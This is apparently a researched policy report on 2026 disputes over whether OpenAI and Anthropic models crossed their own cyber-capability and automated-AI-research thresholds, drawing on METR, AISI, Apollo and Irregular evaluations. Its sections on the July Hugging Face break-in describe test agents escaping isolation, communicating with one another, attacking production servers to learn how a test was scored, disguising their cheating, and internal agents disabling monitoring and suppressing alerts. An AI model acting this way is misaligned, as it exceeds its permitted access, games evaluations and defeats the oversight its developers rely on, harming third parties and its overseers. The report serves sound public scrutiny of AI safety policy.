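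- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making.

None of this shows that the model could run a serious attack alone. Government experts chose the cyber tasks, and Apollo used short tasks and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. The best evidence for OpenAI's claim is that the model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attack challenges, which come closest to testing the disputed ability. The model also failed the Cyber Range scenario that required it to evade a network's defences, after OpenAI closed the accidental shortcut.

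### METR's measurements

METR, a research group that studies what AI models can do by themselves, published an independent estimate on 20 February, 15 days after the release. It measures a model's "time horizon". METR first finds out how long each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

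METR estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's task success horizon at about 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*. In March METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure should be between about 5.2 and 6.5 hours. METR had put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes the previous November, so GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks roughly twice as long. METR had considered the earlier model a low-risk improvement with respect to automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control.

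That is a substantial increase in three months, but it doesn't show long-range autonomy either. The figure measures how difficult a task the model can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long the model can act on its own. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear goals and no opponent. OpenAI never stated how many hours of expert work would amount to long-range autonomy, so there is no threshold to compare the figure with.

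The estimate is also very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that plausible values often range from half the estimate to double it, which for GPT-5.3-Codex would mean about 3 to 13 hours. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated.

Success half the time is also a low standard for a long covert operation, where one mistake can alert the defenders. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

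GPT-5.3-Codex probably could not have carried out a severe attack on a defended network without human direction, so OpenAI may well have been right that it lacked long-range autonomy. But the evidence falls well short of proof, so OpenAI's claim cannot be decided. The Midas Project was right about the evidence when it made the narrower point that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had conceded most of that point on the day of the release.

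### What the July break-in adds

OpenAI's February argument was about a different model from those behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in did not refute it. In a letter to Altman quoted in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, Republican attorneys general named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI had called "even more capable". They also accused OpenAI of running the test without the normal safeguards against high-risk cyber activity.

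A model could easily have lacked long-range autonomy in February while its successors had it in July. Aigazine reported that time horizons were doubling about every 123 days. At that rate, they would have grown about two and a half times between 5 February and 21 July, when OpenAI announced the break-in. Showing that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex would require results from better autonomy tests of that model, or evidence that it had done something comparable to the break-in.

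The break-in is better evidence about the policy. It showed that the danger in the framework's risk column was real, and that OpenAI had only months to prepare for it. OpenAI later found another part of the same danger in its own systems, reporting in October that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards for every High cyber model. Such a rule would have made OpenAI start building them earlier, which is a good argument for the stricter rule but doesn't establish that the rule was already in force.

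### California's response

California's authorities have not published a finding on the February complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Each violation could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires companies to write their own plan, follow it and be honest about it, and lets them change it when necessary.

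The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July break-in. Boone reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Winning on those claims would not by itself show that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. To settle that question, a court would have to decide whether a condition in one column of OpenAI's table limits the requirement in the next column.

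## Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical" cyber capability by July 2026?

The Hugging Face break-in that led to California's lawsuit also started a dispute about Critical, OpenAI's higher cyber threshold. OpenAI had rated its best released model High. Several outsiders thought a model able to attack a real company on its own initiative had to be Critical.

### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that only a few staff used. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but many found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious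 activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The prototype carried out most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had worked out, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Another Sol agent read protected data with a credential that other agents had shared.

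OpenAI also gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, access for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. No human had told them to attack anyone, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

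### Three critics on 25 July

Four days after the disclosure, three people gave Fortune their views on whether this amounted to Critical capability (Nolan, 2026).

Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before going further.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project (the article spells his surname "Johnson") thought "a plain reading" of the definition put the models over the threshold. He pointed out that the attack had run independently for a weekend and had combined several previously unknown flaws. But the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and he wasn't sure that those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI might insist on something more serious, such as control of the kernel, the core of a computer's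 operating system.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about the incident and how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

### The incident against the definition

The Critical definition has two clauses, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

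The first clause requires working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. The July agents found and exploited several unknown flaws without human direction. Johnston's caveat was still a good one, because it is less clear whether those flaws covered all severity levels. The agents gained administrator control in several places, but when agents attacked an operating system's kernel inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July, they adapted an exploit for a flaw that was already public.

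The word "many" is a bigger obstacle, because the unknown flaws OpenAI described were in only two systems, Hugging Face's platform and a commercial product that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. Those systems may well count as critical, since the harms OpenAI lists beside this clause include attacks on its own infrastructure as well as on military and industrial systems.

The second clause, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, fits what happened in July much better. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The framework lists the use of unknown flaws as an example of what makes an operation novel. The agents also had even less direction than the clause describes, because OpenAI had assigned them other tasks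 and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves.

This clause is hard to apply because the framework doesn't define "hardened". OpenAI's High threshold already covers whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, a phrase that is also undefined, so the difference between High and Critical depends partly on the word "reasonably". OpenAI's technical report seems to accept that the targets were hardened, since it concluded that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". However, the agents got into Hugging Face partly by using working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, which made it easier to attack. Some of the defeated systems were also OpenAI's own, which gave the company a reason to call them hardened.

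The fact that many agents carried out the attack together is a weak argument for a lower rating. The definition does refer to a model, and METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately. But a criminal could also run hundreds of copies of a model, and under OpenAI's framework, testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. The normal safeguards were off, and OpenAI believes they would have prevented the break-in. That doesn't support a lower rating either, because the thresholds describe what a model can do without safeguards.

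The prototype therefore probably met the second clause, although OpenAI could defend a High rating by arguing that Hugging Face was only reasonably hardened. The incident doesn't show that the prototype met the first clause. It is also poor evidence that Sol met either clause, because Sol mostly repeated what other agents had found.

### The ratings OpenAI gave

On 7 August, 13 days after the Fortune article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. In the same statement, OpenAI kept Sol at High.

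| Model | Part in the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minor | High |
| Research prototype | Main | None published |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | Precautionary ruling on 7 August, found Critical on 1 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Critical, November |

The evidence in OpenAI's September announcement mostly concerned the first clause. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. This is close to the deep access that Johnston had said might be missing in July.

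Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than Sol on the new test, during which it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

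OpenAI inferred from Astra's success against two difficult targets, a browser and an operating system, that it could attack "many" critical systems. That inference is reasonable, since no test would attack hundreds of critical systems. But having read "many" this loosely for Astra, OpenAI can't easily use the same word to argue that the July prototype fell below the threshold. Severity is a better way to distinguish the two models, because the flaws Astra found gave deeper control over more heavily defended software.

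OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the model probably had much of this ability by the end of July. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the break-in, and the test results that led to the 7 August statement came only days after the pause. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model from the same family used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI stresses that this model's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different from Astra's.

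### The model without a rating

OpenAI has not published a decision on whether the prototype at the centre of the dispute reached Critical. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and said the company had deactivated and encrypted it. According to the technical report, the prototype was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The report does not classify the model as above or below Critical.

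OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report on 26 August, came close to describing the threshold. It stated that OpenAI's models could now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards were insufficient. Six days later, OpenAI described Astra's Critical capability in similar terms, but specified unknown flaws and many well-protected systems. It also called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level". OpenAI had therefore not designated the prototype as Critical, but it had not announced that the prototype fell short either. The August statement that OpenAI had assessed "previous models, including" Sol at High may or may not cover the prototype.

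METR investigated how the agents communicated, why they joined the attack and how they tried to disguise their cheating. It did not set out to determine whether the models had reached "Critical" cyber capability.

OpenAI may have stayed silent because its framework commits it to publishing results for major deployments, and it could argue that a prototype with a handful of users did not count as one. But the framework's safeguards for Critical models apply during development, so the prototype's rating mattered even if no customer would ever use it. OpenAI had been running the July tests to measure this model's cyber ability, so it presumably has at least some of the scores needed to rate it.

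### Outside tests of Sol and Astra

Two outside groups have compared Sol with the first Astra model. Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, used two sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, a model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a whole attack, including recovering from its own mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

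| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Success in every completed run |

Irregular's results show a large improvement, but on their own they could be used to argue that both models were High or that both were Critical. Sol already succeeded on 17% of the hard challenges, and Astra still failed all the elite ones.

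AISI's result, published on 1 December, shows a much larger gap between the two models. Earlier AISI networks had contained a weak route for models to find. The Zero Energy network had no such route, and its design followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

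GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen before on its networks. It was only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

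This is good evidence for a Critical rating under the second clause. Given a goal and a hardened target, the models found their own way in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra was also consistent, succeeding 12 times in a row. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

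The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring capability but means the results don't describe what ordinary users can do. The network had no active defenders, whereas staff at a real company might have noticed an intruder during a run of 15 or 40 hours and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into many real ones.

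Sol failed every attempt even though its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A failure is normally weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but two other models always passed the same test, and Irregular also found Sol well behind the first of them. "High" therefore looks like the right rating for Sol. Its part in the July break-in is consistent with that rating, because an agent that can repeat a shared attack may still be unable to work out a new one.

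AISI's test gives no direct information about the July prototype. The prototype was about as large as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent, and in July it worked out attacks that Sol agents only repeated. Its rating should probably be higher than Sol's, but these results don't show how much higher.

### Verdicts on the three critics

Calvin and Wildeford each made one claim that can be checked, and Johnston made two. His second, which he made to Fortune, was that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". OpenAI had cited a lack of this ability in its February dispute with his group.

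| Claim on 25 July 2026 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin: the unreleased model appears to be Critical | OpenAI published no rating for it, but found Astra Critical 38 days later | Right about the threshold but early or wrong about the model |
| Johnston: the models in the break-in appear to be Critical | As above for the prototype; OpenAI kept Sol at High, and Sol failed AISI's test | The same for the prototype; not borne out for Sol |
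| Johnston: the model that attacked Hugging Face has long-range autonomy | The technical report describes days of activity without human direction | Borne out |
| Wildeford: if this is not Critical, OpenAI must explain why | OpenAI explained the incident but not the prototype's rating | Borne out, as a complaint about evidence |

The verdict on Calvin is probably a little harsh. He said only how things looked, and his claim was about the model that OpenAI later identified as the main attacker. If OpenAI correctly described the targets as hardened, he was right. But neither OpenAI nor an outside tester has confirmed his claim, and Astra's rating can't confirm it because Astra is a different and probably stronger model.

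Johnston may not have meant to include Sol. Fortune described his view as about "the models", but the words it quoted may refer to just the main attacker. His caveat about severity held up well, because OpenAI later based its finding about Astra largely on attacks of the kind he had described.

His claim about autonomy is the easiest to score, because the break-in was itself a long cyberattack that no human directed.

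Wildeford had not claimed that the model was Critical, so he can't be credited with predicting Astra's rating. He had asked for an account of the incident and an explanation of the threshold. OpenAI gave a detailed account of the incident in August. In September it explained why Astra was over the threshold, which helps outsiders understand how the company applies it. It still has not explained where the prototype stood relative to the threshold.

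### What a Critical rating required OpenAI to do

Critics expected a pause because the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did pause a good deal of work, but it did not attribute this to the rule.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 25 July, the day the Fortune article appeared, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI did what the rule required, but only after the break-in and without ruling that the prototype was Critical.

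OpenAI treated Astra less strictly. After the two-week pause, it kept its largest planned training run on hold and required stronger isolation and monitoring for other work. In its 7 August statement, it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 18 August a significant number were still on hold, but others had resumed. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

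Most of the pause was therefore over by the time of the formal finding. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so by then. On a stricter reading, the halt should have started on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was over the threshold. The text only partly supports this reading. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not clearly require all work to stop.

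Outsiders can't easily check whether the new safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI had not said in advance what standard safeguards at the Critical level would have to meet. In effect, it worked out the standard while developing the model that had to meet it. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

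In OpenAI's published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, and Sol refused 59%. In another OpenAI test, modelled on the July incident, Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These results suggest Astra was safer to release than its capability alone would imply, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere.

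OpenAI's record before the break-in is harder to defend. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, a security alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, and they decided to let it continue. The company resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents got back onto the internet. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

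## Were critics right to doubt Anthropic's rulings on automated AI research?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and the main attacker was a model that no customer had used. Anthropic's AI research threshold is also about what models do inside the company that builds them. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, each model can help produce the next one sooner, and dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic ruled several times in 2026 that it had not reached this threshold, then declared on 10 November that it had.

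### From replacing a junior researcher to doubling the pace

In March 2025, Anthropic set the lower of two levels at AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper level was AI that caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced both levels with a broader threshold for automated research, which the company reworded in April and July.

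Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

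Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training uses three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year's gain would be about 81-fold (9 × 9). This is a much harder test to meet than doubling how much each researcher gets done, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

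Because the definition changed, the November declaration can't confirm a claim from early February that Claude could do a junior researcher's job. The July revision also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Anthropic decided that doubling the pace of progress would not count if other factors slowed progress so much that the overall pace stayed the same. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI had made progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even if the threshold had not been crossed.

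The wording did not change between 8 July and the November declaration, so claims from those months are easier to compare.

### A survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate research and development in key fields, and rated the risk very low. Anthropic based this ruling mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Its automated tests could no longer support such a ruling, because models were scoring near the top on most of them.

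METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 participants did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

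That summary was wrong about one person, who never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a conversation, and one gave no answer. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant fault because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR later removed the point from the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

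Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 19 days before it rewrote the threshold, and the model's system card already reported the survey. The staff had therefore answered a question about the old entry-level test, and Anthropic used their answers to argue that the model was well short of the new threshold. The argument works for full automation, since a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff. But a model could speed up senior researchers a great deal without replacing anyone, so the argument fails for acceleration.

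METR similarly objected that progress could become much faster without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

### Why METR rejected the evidence and accepted the conclusion

METR's main complaint about the survey was that "less than 50%" covers too wide a range. If all fifteen respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was 1%. A 40% chance of reaching the threshold within three months could hardly support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in a percentage.

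The survey's wording may also have discouraged alarming answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

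Based on its controlled trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, wunan pointed out that METR's trial had found that people tend to overestimate the help they get. Staff who overrated Claude would have been more likely to report a crossing, so this error could have pushed the survey the other way. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much, which is another reason to give the survey's 16 answers little weight.

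Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which helped but would not have been enough on their own.

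Anthropic made its ruling in February, before it could draw on the months of public use. The ruling was very probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown this at the time. METR's position deserves some trust because METR criticised Anthropic even though the terms of the pilot gave the company a general veto over publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

The critic whom wunan quoted had made a related complaint about a system card. All its AI research tests were close to saturation, and the heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The critic thought these numbers were probably inflated, but argued that the card contained "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration". Like METR, this critic questioned the evidence but did not claim that a model had crossed the threshold.

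### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026, Anthropic was much less confident. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company merged into its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its August risk report, describing the situation on 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

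In the private version, Anthropic came closer to conceding a crossing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate there was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

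"Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate of 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was, because the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July.

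Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, which it planned to use only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compared the published scores. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and may not have given it a full range of general skills.

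Mowshowitz also predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He thought companies should honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, because the point was to agree on the response in advance.

Anthropic ruled again on 1 September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model was well below its human researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The second judgment is less reassuring than it sounds, because the July definition is about the trend itself, and a model can be in line with a trend that is close to the threshold.

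Outside tests in this period mostly concerned full automation. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model chose poor measures of success to pursue and sometimes misread subtle instructions. But it did well enough that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities.

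### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's next study looked at the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

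METR started from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It included unreleased models and dated them by when most employees could use them. Unreleased models matter because a model that helps with research inside the company may never appear in the public record. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

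| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so that assumption determines whether a five-point rise near the top represents more progress than one lower down. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

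The lower figure for all developers suggests that part of the increase may come from an unusually low starting point. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, though that figure is a subjective guess. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

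In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. Even if the figure were accurate, research might not progress 12 times faster, because researchers may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and many of those experiments will lead nowhere. METR staff argued in a note posted that summer that the uplift to Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than twofold. For the same reason, an uplift of that size would not by itself have met the threshold.

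The main estimate was higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected one, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks earlier.

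### Did METR's figures put Anthropic over the threshold?

METR's result was about "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer or person can check, while the threshold is about AI capabilities in general. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, and nobody knows how far the result applies to open-ended research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to try.

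The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses the pace the company would expect without much help from AI. Suppose progress in October 2026 was exactly twice as fast as the old average, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old average, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which on a strict reading falls short of a doubling.

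A looser reading is also reasonable. The policy requires only that a substantial part of the doubling plausibly comes from automation, and this condition would have little purpose if the comparison already excluded all other causes. On this reading, a doubling from all causes combined is enough if 80% of it comes from AI. METR's central figures therefore put Anthropic very close to the threshold, and the result could depend on the policy's wording.

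Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI 2025 survey and now works at METR, took the less strict view. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

### The missing evidence

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. The benchmark index in the public version may therefore not be the strongest part of METR's argument.

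Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If the threshold is about a dangerous acceleration of AI, there is a good safety argument against publishing instructions for it. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company decided what to remove.

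Because of the redactions, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The METR team also wasn't unanimous about its main conclusion. Mowshowitz read the assessment as implying that the redacted evidence made the case stronger, which may be right, but an outsider who distrusts the benchmark estimate can't check.

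### Two rulings in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and some of its most important statements about the threshold appeared in its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors. Zinner compared the successive versions of the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
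| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past until after it happened |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

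In the last version, Anthropic said it was not basing the decision on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

The rulings of 9 and 10 November can both be true because the July definition covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. Suppose the company estimated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and expected 2.5 times once its next models were at work. Mythos 5.2 would not have brought about a doubling, but Anthropic would expect one, and that is enough to meet the threshold. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

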